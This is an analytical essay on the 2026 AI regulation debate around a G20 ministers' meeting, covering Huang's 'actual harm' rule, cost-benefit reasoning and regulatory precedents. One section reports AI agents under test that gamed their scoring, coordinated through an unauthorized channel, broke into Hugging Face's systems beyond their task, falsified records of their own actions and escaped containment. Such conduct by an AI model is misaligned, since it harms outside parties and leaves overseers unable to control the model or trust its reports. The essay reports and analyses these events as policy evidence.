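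Texas Republicans were already moving away from Trump's tone on data centers. Governor Greg Abbott, in a close race for re-election, introduced stricter rules for them, and Attorney General Ken Paxton, then running for the Senate, also took a harder line on them. Both lost in November. Ruddock reported that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's tax exemption and that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

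Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3. They voted against data centers on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities banned data centers outright, and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would allow a small research facility but rule out a campus like the one proposed in Wake County. A community in Wisconsin will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million.

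The result of 40 out of 41 somewhat overstates the opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and some were only advisory. Still, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, linked the ballot results to worries about electricity costs and local control.

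Data centers' effect on the races for Congress and governor is less certain. Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers won many of these races, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026). In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". But the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and these candidates ran on other issues too. The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers.

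Opposition to data centers does not strictly follow party lines. Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April but said she would sign a shorter one. New York has adopted a moratorium. Kremer criticized Republicans for giving technology companies a "free pass" but opposed moratoriums. She wanted developers to be open about their plans and accountable for their promises.

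Companies have begun to offer some of that. On October 2 Amazon promised $1 billion for towns with data centers, according to AFP's *Amazon vows $1 bn for data center towns, decries 'myths'* (2026). The company also pledged that its sites would not drive up local electricity bills and that it would publish their energy and water use every year. The yearly figures may be the most useful part, since residents of The Dalles learned how much water Google used only after a legal fight ended. The pledge on bills will be harder to check, because electricity bills do not separately list a data center's effect on regional power prices.

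Two days after the election, a coalition of technology companies and environmental groups was negotiating a national framework for data centers, according to a document described in AFP's *Big tech, green groups in talks over data centre guardrails* (2026). An agreement could set common standards for power and water, but it could not lift the bans that Ohio towns had just passed.

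## Huang's rule of regulating actual and not hypothetical harm

Jensen Huang told the ministers not to regulate harms that haven't happened. "Don't regulate hypothetical theoretical harm, regulate actual and pragmatic harm," he said, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Many of the worst harms that people fear from AI itself are still hypothetical, while a town can measure, at least roughly, the noise, dirty air and higher electricity bills from data centers. Huang repeated the advice to reporters afterwards, arguing that AI was still "in its formative stages". He also said that every company had to take it upon itself to develop the technology safely, The Star reported.

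Huang wanted companies to take precautions before anything went wrong, and governments to step in afterwards. Elon Musk had argued the day before that new technology should be allowed by default. Sam Altman told the ministers that worrying was how people anticipated problems.

### A strict and a mild reading

Huang's rule leaves it unclear what to do about harm that hasn't happened but probably will. Suppose a hospital tries out an AI system that calculates drug doses. The system gets several doses badly wrong, but nurses catch every mistake before a patient takes the drug. Read strictly, the rule would stop a regulator from acting because nobody has been hurt. But if the rule excludes only speculation, the regulator can act, because the errors are good evidence that somebody will be hurt.

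Huang's words in Chapel Hill support the strict reading. Harm that hasn't happened is hypothetical however likely it is, and he didn't mention any amount of evidence that would justify acting sooner. "Pragmatic" is vague enough to allow the milder reading but doesn't require it. The Standard reported that he wanted rules for real-world problems, which fits either reading.

On September 15, Huang told a software conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Taken literally, that would rule out new laws even after harm had occurred. He was more flexible two days later in Scotland, where he said authorities should watch for cases where a use of AI "goes wrong" and add to existing laws when needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He also said companies should test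 products strictly in sealed laboratories before releasing them.

Huang came closest to the mild reading of his rule in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. If AI laboratories had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). A government that closed a laboratory for that reason might be acting before any harm occurred. But Huang didn't believe the laboratories lacked that control, and otherwise he wanted governments to apply existing laws.

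### Reasons to wait for the harm

Huang said little in Chapel Hill about why governments should wait to regulate AI, beyond calling it a young technology. The case for waiting depends on four claims: predictions about a young technology are unreliable, early rules lock in mistakes, people lose benefits when the technology is delayed, and harm can be corrected afterwards.

There is good evidence that predictions about AI are unreliable. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A law based on that fear might have banned a model that now looks harmless. But forecasters also miss harms that do occur, so their poor record is no reason to assume that a technology is safe. A warning based on a model's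 misbehavior in tests also deserves more trust than one based on a thought experiment.

Early rules can go out of date. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with obligations that depended mainly on what a system was for. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had largely left out. They could add them only because the law hadn't passed yet. Lawmakers can limit this problem by giving a rule an expiry date, or by requiring a result and letting companies choose how to achieve it.

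If AI eventually adds 6% to a world economy of $100 trillion, in line with the middle of the estimates that the World Bank reviewed, delaying all of that progress by one month would cost about $500 billion. Few rules would delay all of it, though. If a regulator spends a month examining one new model, people can keep using the existing ones, and they lose only a month of whatever the new model does better.

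Medicine offers a real example of the downside of stricter regulation. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but patients probably lost some good ones too.

The claim that people can correct harm afterwards is plausible for much software. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline for everyone and restored them 19 days later with a better filter, whereas no carmaker could replace a million faulty brakes that quickly. Huang also expected the threat of civil and criminal liability to make companies careful.

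The Harvard economist Steven Shavell examined when the threat of lawsuits is enough in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is true of AI laboratories. Lawsuits deter poorly when a company couldn't pay for the damage or when victims can't tell who caused it. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. Some mistakes with AI also can't be undone; for example, nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

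Huang also argued in San Francisco that market forces already push companies not to release unsafe products, according to Сизов (2026), in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia*, a report on a Ukrainian news site. Market pressure works best when the people at risk are the company's own customers, who can buy from someone else, and does much less to protect people who aren't customers. Сизов also pointed out that well-meaning companies still ship faulty software with consequences they didn't foresee.

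### The Collingridge dilemma

Huang treated AI's newness as a reason to delay regulation. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing such decisions, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its direction, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

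Leaded gasoline is an example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health scientists were warning about lead poisoning within two years. Evidence that it harmed the general population took decades to build up, and by then refineries and car engines depended on the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

AI companies are quickly building data centers, products and customer relationships, so rules that would be easy to adopt today may be difficult to adopt in five years. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argued in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

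Collingridge advised people to keep a technology easy to correct, so that discovering harm late would matter less. He didn't recommend regulating early on a guess. For AI, his advice might mean requiring laboratories to report accidents, or requiring hospitals that use AI to keep a way of working without it. Such rules don't depend on predicting a particular disaster. They would also make Huang's advice safer to follow, since a government that waits for harm needs to learn of it promptly and be able to respond.

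### What a rule is worth

Whether to act on a predicted harm depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how much a rule would help. Let *p* be the chance of the harm in a given year, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of that loss that a rule would avert, and *c* the yearly cost of the rule, including any benefits it delays. The rule is worth having when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

The table applies this test to two invented cases. In one, faulty AI billing systems overcharge customers. In the other, AI contributes to an irreversible catastrophe. The rule for each case costs $50 million a year.

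| | Billing errors | Irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year (*p*) | 90% | 0.1% |
| Loss (*L*) | $200 million | $10 trillion |
| Share averted (*r*) | 50% | 10% |
| Expected saving per year | $90 million | $1 billion |
| Lowest *p* at which the rule is worth $50 million | 50% | 0.005% |

Both rules pass. The rule against catastrophe saves 11 times as much on average, even though it is less effective and the harm will probably not happen within a century.

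Read strictly, Huang's advice means treating *p* as zero until the harm occurs. The expected saving is then also zero, however large the loss, so no rule that costs anything can pass a cost-benefit test.

Waiting is a small mistake in the case of the billing errors. The government gives up a net $40 million for each year it waits, but it will probably wait only about a year. By then it will know what the errors cost and what causes them, so it may well write a better rule. Waiting is often sensible for frequent, minor harms, and most of the harm AI does may be of this kind.

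Waiting for a catastrophe to happen before regulating defeats the purpose of the rule, because the government wanted to prevent the first one. The four years since ChatGPT came out have passed without a catastrophe, but they give a government almost no evidence about whether the yearly chance of one is zero or 0.1%. The chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe would be 100% in the first case and 99.6% in the second.

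In September, Huang told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Dina noted that the laboratories don't use that number and instead publish risk estimates and safety thresholds. The chance may well be tiny, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths. Rounding it to zero hides a risk that might be worth spending some money to reduce.

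The test doesn't justify every precaution. If the chance of the catastrophe in the table were one in a million a year, the rule would save only $1 million on average and wouldn't be worth $50 million. The share averted can also be close to zero, for example if a rule only moves dangerous work to another country. And since anyone can imagine an enormous loss, a government that accepted every proposed value of *p* could end up banning almost anything.

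Huang is right to be wary of that, but requiring evidence of risk addresses it better than waiting for damage. A regulator needs only some reason to think that *p* is above the lowest value that would justify the rule, which is 1 in 20,000 a year for the catastrophe in the table. Governments can also reduce *L* directly. Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, favored strengthening defenses, which need not slow AI developers.

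### Airplanes and medicines

In Scotland, Huang compared an untested AI product to an airplane engine that wasn't ready for release, and called thorough testing "good old-fashioned engineering". But an engine maker doesn't decide alone when its engine is ready, because American regulators must certify a new type before an airline can fly passengers with it. Among other things, the manufacturer has to break off a fan blade at full speed and show that the casing holds the fragments. The engine hasn't hurt anyone at that point, so on the strict reading of his rule, the requirement addresses a hypothetical harm.

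Aviation also shows what can happen when regulators leave too much to companies. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though Boeing had strong commercial reasons to prevent such crashes.

Approval before sale is also the norm for medicines. In the United States, it began after a toxic liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling any new drug. Huang could fairly point out that Congress acted on actual harm, but it treated one disaster as sufficient reason to cover every later drug, including those that had never hurt anyone.

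The law's value became clear with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it in 1960 because the company's safety data were inadequate. Doctors hadn't yet linked the drug to birth defects, so she prevented a harm that she hadn't predicted. This weakens the argument that governments can't act early because predictions are unreliable, since a regulator doesn't have to guess how a product will fail when the company has to show that it is safe.

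The comparison with drug approval is limited because a general-purpose AI model has far more uses than a drug, and tests for dangerous AI behavior are much less mature than clinical trials. Regulators could therefore hold up a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. This is a good argument against requiring drug-style approval for every AI product, but the immature tests are also a reason to doubt that companies can tell when their models are ready.

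### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, seven weeks before Huang spoke, a large group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, although no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it announced the incident on July 21. AI researchers had predicted this harm for years.

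METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

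Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Hugging Face concluded from its investigation that they wanted the test answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR was better placed to judge their motives because it could read records of the agents' reasoning. Some of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

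The investigation was short for such a large incident. METR had about 1,300 long records to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it said so. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. These limits leave some uncertainty about the numbers and motives, but the attack itself is not in doubt because OpenAI and Hugging Face both acknowledged it.

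In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had already warned of the general danger that an AI system might find ways to score well without doing what its designers intended. A government that followed the strict reading of Huang's rule would have had to treat this danger as hypothetical until July 2026, at least for attacks on outside companies. By September 2, a week after METR published its findings, it was actual harm by Huang's own standard, so his rule would have allowed the ministers to regulate how laboratories contain their agents.

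Huang's later advice to regulate products would not have addressed this problem. In Scotland he blamed AI's security troubles on products that weren't ready for release, and recommended testing them in sealed laboratories. But these agents were already being tested, and the laboratory's seal failed. The incident also fell outside medicine, transport and the other sectors whose existing rules he thought sufficient. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) similarly objected to relying on existing agencies, which it called ill-equipped for autonomous systems.

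The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. Someone who favors waiting could say that this is how learning from actual harm ought to work, since the first accident did little damage and everyone now knows what to fix. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The damage was small largely by luck. The agents were trying to get a better score, and the same abilities could have done far more harm if they had pursued another goal or attacked a hospital.

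Fixing the problem afterwards has also been hard. METR acknowledged in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months. Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found such changes, all of them minor, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. In August, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Fortune reported that in September OpenAI said agents had escaped a secure environment again and that it was pausing training for a second time.

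### California's lawsuit

Huang told Klein that there were already plenty of laws and that governments should apply them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to do so on November 16, 2026, when he sued OpenAI under the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he alleged that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

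The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, governments that wait for actual harm before regulating may not hear about most of it. Other states have also demanded transparency from the company, including Pennsylvania, which joined a coalition of 15, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

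OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The company has a point, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported models doing things in tests that their developers hadn't planned or had prohibited. But a shared problem is a better argument for a common rule than for no rule, because a lawsuit against one company binds only that company.

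The fines may not deter anyone. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, and an order to surrender profits or change how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more than the fines. The case was still at an early stage in December, so it is too soon to tell whether existing law is enough.

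*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. So California blames OpenAI for failing to act on a harm that was still hypothetical. American accident law often works this way. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, which is almost the same as the test above. Bonta isn't suing for negligence, but under the existing law that Huang wants governments to apply, companies are already expected to weigh hypothetical harm, and Huang hasn't explained why governments should ignore it.

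### What Virkkunen and McDonald said

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, mentioned the recent attacks by "rogue AI models" in an interview after the meeting, The Star reported. She said that AI was creating opportunities and that the EU was eager to encourage innovation, but that governments would have to coordinate closely on the new threats, including "how we prepare for these kind of risks". She admitted that agreement among so many countries was difficult.

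Her position fits the mild reading. She used past harm as evidence about possible future harm, much as Congress did with medicines in 1938. More such evidence came in late November, when a cyberattack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that the attackers had used AI tools, though welfare and pension payments continued as usual.

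Chris McDonald, the British innovation minister, was more concerned with public trust, and said in Chapel Hill that governments had to protect it while pursuing growth from AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News. His point bears on a part of Huang's argument that Virkkunen's remarks don't address. Huang warned that countries would suffer if their leaders talked about AI "with fear, with uncertainty", because people would then fail to adopt it. But people may also refuse to use AI because they think nobody is checking it. If so, a country that waits for serious harm before it regulates could fall behind for the same reason, since one bad accident might put people off AI for years.

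McDonald wasn't reported to have proposed a particular rule, and regulation doesn't always create trust. A form that every chatbot user has to click through would probably annoy people without reassuring them. Independent safety tests with published results would be more likely to build trust, because people could see whether a company kept its promises.

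## Altman's case for worry, and where the other executives stood

Huang told the ministers that talking about AI with fear could leave a country behind. Sam Altman spoke to them later that day and defended some of that fear. "Worry is warranted," he said, because it is "how we anticipate problems", Hürriyet Daily News reported. He compared AI to the fires that once swept through cities and led people to develop fire safety systems, according to the Chinese financial site Sina Finance's *黄仁勋呼吁建设数据中心 奥特曼强调拥抱AI* (2026).

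Cities tended to adopt fire rules after they had burned, which makes fire an odd example of anticipation. London began requiring brick or stone walls after the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,000 houses. New York State rewrote its factory laws after the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, which killed 146 garment workers. Huang could cite both as examples of regulation that responded to actual harm.

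The example better fits what happened after the fire. A fire code covers buildings that have never burned, and an inspector can close a theater with locked exits before anyone is hurt. On this reading, people need one disaster to take a danger seriously, and worry helps them prevent the next. That is reasonable when a society can recover from the loss, as London did. It doesn't work for an irreversible loss, so Altman needed another reason to be careful before the first AI catastrophe. He had one, but he seems to have given it to journalists and not to the ministers.

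### What Altman told Axios the same day

Just before addressing the ministers, Altman told Axios that AI models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that people were "sailing in unknown waters". He thought this made caution "extremely warranted". He also expected that progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) would set the industry's pace from then on.

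| Subject | To the ministers | To Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Worry helps people anticipate problems | Models are becoming superhuman in many ways |
| Pace | No reported remark | Safety work will limit how fast companies can move |
| Government | Countries will regulate AI in different ways | Work with safety institutes will matter more as models improve |
| Tone | OpenAI rejects both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" | The same, and some people use doomerism to gain power |
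| Wealth | OpenAI doesn't want to take all the value | No reported remark |

The ministers therefore heard that worry was justified without hearing Altman's main reason for it, with one possible exception. A Taiwanese article, *OpenAI執行長阿特曼，出席G20創新部長會議* (陳, 2026), reported that he warned on stage that cyberattacks and biological threats could hold back AI if nobody dealt with them in time. But most of that article is commentary, and the other accounts of his talk don't include the warning.

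Superhuman ability becomes dangerous when a system can also act in the world and pursues something its developers didn't intend. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and have harmed nobody. OpenAI's agents met all three conditions when they attacked Hugging Face in July. That makes the attack better evidence for worry than the general speed of progress, which Altman told Axios he was relying on instead.

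Altman used "doomerism" to mean exaggerated predictions of catastrophe. He objected to people using it "for the sake of trying to have more power, control or enforce a worldview", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. His objection is to their motives, but someone with bad motives can still be right about a risk. His description of OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists" has a similar weakness, since the truth need not lie halfway between the optimists and the pessimists.

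### Concentrated wealth and power

Altman also warned the ministers that AI could concentrate wealth. He said OpenAI did not want to be the only company or "suck up all value", because that would be bad for global stability. Reports of his talk don't mention any proposal to prevent this, such as a tax or a limit on market share.

On September 14, Altman wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of AI, or one person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power. He said that avoiding both meant following a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

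The path is narrow because measures against one danger can worsen the other. If only two or three closely supervised companies may build the strongest models, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies become very powerful. If everyone can download the models, power spreads more widely, but nobody can supervise all the users.

### What he wanted governments to do

Altman asked the ministers for very little regulation. He told them they would take "many different approaches" to regulating AI but had to use it, ABC11 reported. He said OpenAI would put enough constraints on its systems to avoid catastrophic risks and would otherwise respect each country's sovereignty, even if it disliked some of the ways people used them. Two days earlier, the European Union had classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which brings stricter scrutiny, according to Gizmodo.

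Altman had asked for much more in 2023, when he proposed in US Senate testimony a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. He told Axios in Chapel Hill that he had expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" after that testimony. He said it hadn't because the technology moved so fast and it was hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. His American hosts were urging other governments not to create new AI regulators, and he wasn't reported to have repeated his proposal for one.

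Altman's clearest request was for closer work with safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models and advise on their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes test models but don't license them, so a government could do what he asked and still follow the American advice against new regulators.

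In June, AI executives had made a more ambitious proposal to G7 leaders for a global forum on standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. An OpenAI official said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis. The board's standards aren't legally binding, but many countries write them into their own rules. The ministers in Chapel Hill would have been a natural audience for the idea, but the coverage doesn't mention Altman raising it.

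### The review of Astra

Before the meeting, the Trump administration had examined OpenAI's next model, Astra, under its voluntary framework for pre-release review. The framework lets a company give officials access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before the public can use it. Altman confirmed the review to Axios and called it a "productive process". He said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra shortly after the meeting.

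Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability, a level at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

It is hard to tell how much protection the review gave. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders don't know what officials test for, what counts as failing or what happens to a model that fails. Altman might call the process productive because officials found a serious flaw and OpenAI fixed it, or because officials asked OpenAI for almost nothing.

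The review may also have been less voluntary than it sounds. In June the government had used a single letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which gave other companies a strong reason to cooperate before their own releases. That might make the reviews more effective, but the government could also pressure companies to meet demands that no law authorizes and that the public can't see.

### Huang and Altman compared

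| Question | Huang | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Must a country use AI? | Yes; being left behind is the worst outcome | Yes; it is "non-negotiable" |
| Must it host data centers? | Yes | No; it can rent capacity |
| What will happen to jobs? | AI will automate tasks, but the purpose of jobs will remain | AI will bring a boom in small businesses |
| How should people talk about risk? | Without fear, which discourages adoption | With some worry, which helps prevent problems |
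| When should governments act? | After actual harm | He gave the ministers no rule, but supports testing before release |
| Who is responsible for safety? | Companies, which should develop AI safely | Companies, working with safety institutes |

The two men largely agreed about the use of AI and its effect on jobs. Altman predicted "the greatest boom in entrepreneurship" the world had ever seen. AI can make it cheaper to start a business, since a founder can now have software written without hiring a programmer. But people also start businesses because they have lost their jobs, so more new companies would not by themselves show that workers were better off. In a May survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and 6% expected an increase, ABC11 reported.

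On stage, Altman and Huang differed about risk mostly in tone. Altman said worry was justified, but he didn't ask the ministers to adopt any rule that Huang had opposed. Both left the main responsibility for safety with the companies, so a minister who wanted to do as little as possible could have agreed with either of them.

Altman and Huang did differ on pre-release review, though. Altman welcomed it and wanted more of it. A strict reading of Huang's rule would not allow it, because a government that examines a model before anyone has used it is looking for harm that hasn't happened. But Altman didn't say review should be compulsory, so the difference was smaller than it would have been if he had repeated what he told the Senate in 2023.

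The disagreement grew after the meeting. At the San Francisco software conference where Huang said no new laws were needed, Altman said the world was right to be afraid of AI's power. He also said a company's commitment to safety shouldn't depend on what its rivals did (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). By then he was also calling for industry-wide safety standards.

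### Musk, Zuckerberg, Hassabis and Karp

Elon Musk's position in Chapel Hill was close to Huang's. He said governments should permit new technology by default and regulate it if problems arose, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Yet less than two weeks later, Scribner listed him with Altman and Dario Amodei among the executives calling for AI development to slow down. The two views are compatible if the most powerful AI is an exception to permission by default, but the reports from Chapel Hill don't mention such an exception.

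Mark Zuckerberg's plea for open-weight models suits Meta, which has released many of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their models closed. Open-weight models would also address part of Altman's concern about concentrated power, since no company can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. For the same reason, testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

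Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the clearest call for governments to take some responsibility when he asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests. His request went further than Altman's remarks on stage, although a test matters much less if a company can release a model that fails it. Hassabis also called human-level AI an opportunity that the world had to seize and hoped it would help treat hundreds of diseases, according to iNews24, which didn't mention the tests.

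Alex Karp of Palantir took nearly the opposite view, telling reporters that countries that regulate AI to protect themselves are hurt by doing so. That may be true of some rules, such as a ban on using AI to read medical scans, which could lead to deaths. But Karp's claim covers regulation in general, and a requirement to report serious accidents would do a country very little harm. The coverage includes no evidence from Karp for his claim.

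### Anthropic's return to favor

Tom Brown's appearance for Anthropic was partly a sign that the company had made peace with the Trump administration. The two had clashed for months over national security and AI safeguards. Besides the export controls in June, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick*. Anthropic was still challenging a separate Pentagon designation in an appeals court.

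Brown had helped repair the relationship through several conversations with Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On September 1, Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked."

On stage the next day, Brown said he "really" loved Trump's post attacking opponents of data centers, and described the buildings as a source of jobs, taxes and power for the grid. His reported remarks covered construction and electricity but not how governments should regulate AI. He may well have believed what he said, and Anthropic needs data centers. But a company that depends on officials' goodwill also has good reason not to argue with them in front of foreign ministers.

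Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere. On the day Brown spoke, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was temporarily slowing its development of AI. Anthropic also said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdown "a good first step" but wanted limits that outsiders could predict and verify.

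### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive wanted much stronger regulation than anyone was reported to have proposed on stage in Chapel Hill. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would have to undergo independent tests for four risks:

- cyberattacks
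- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these areas, and the law would need protections against political favoritism. The tests could come from a public agency or from private organizations that the government authorized and inspected.

Amodei had earlier thought such rules were unwise. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed useless requirements and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, showed how much frontier models could threaten computer security, and he wrote that the risks were now "clearly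 here."

Amodei, like Huang, sees a danger in regulating a technology before anyone understands it. But Amodei uses the time before regulation to collect evidence, and he counts a model's dangerous abilities as evidence even if nobody has yet used them to do serious damage. He wants governments to act on the risk of biological weapons now, though he thinks it may arrive later than the cyber risk.

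### The dispute with Sacks

In August, David Sacks called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that many Americans associate with long waits. He argued that models would queue for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, caught up. The risk of a queue is real but depends on staffing. If five companies each released four frontier models a year and each review took 30 days, the reviews would take 600 days in total. One team reviewing one model at a time could not keep up, but two could, and three would leave room for releases that came close together.

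Kahn noted that China does regulate AI and has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. But Sacks was concerned about delays in releasing frontier models, which those rules don't cause. A better answer to him is that a 30-day review would use up only a small part of the American lead, which Amodei puts at six to 12 months or less.

Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. OpenAI has faced similar criticism for supporting some regulation. The argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance cost every company $20 million a year, a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on it. Anthropic, whose yearly revenue was running at about $65 billion in August, would spend 0.03%.

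Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed leading companies and helped smaller ones. Many of the laws it supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most capable models. Such exemptions address much of the criticism. If companies with revenue below $500 million were exempt, the startup in the example would pay nothing, and a company just above the limit would pay 4% of its revenue.

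The exemption helps less if it depends on training compute, as in Amodei's June proposal. A small company trying to compete at the frontier would cross the compute threshold and have to pay for the tests. But it would already be spending far more than $20 million on training, so the chips would be a much larger obstacle than the rules.

An unpublished review could protect the leading companies more than a published law would. OpenAI's staff know what officials asked about Astra, while a new competitor can't look up what it would have to show. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should therefore want the White House to publish its framework.

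Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks himself thought it was "too powerful to centralize". But Amodei had said he wanted rules that allowed open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He doubted that these models would spread power much, because training and running them still takes a lot of compute.

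### The delay in training Anthropic's next model

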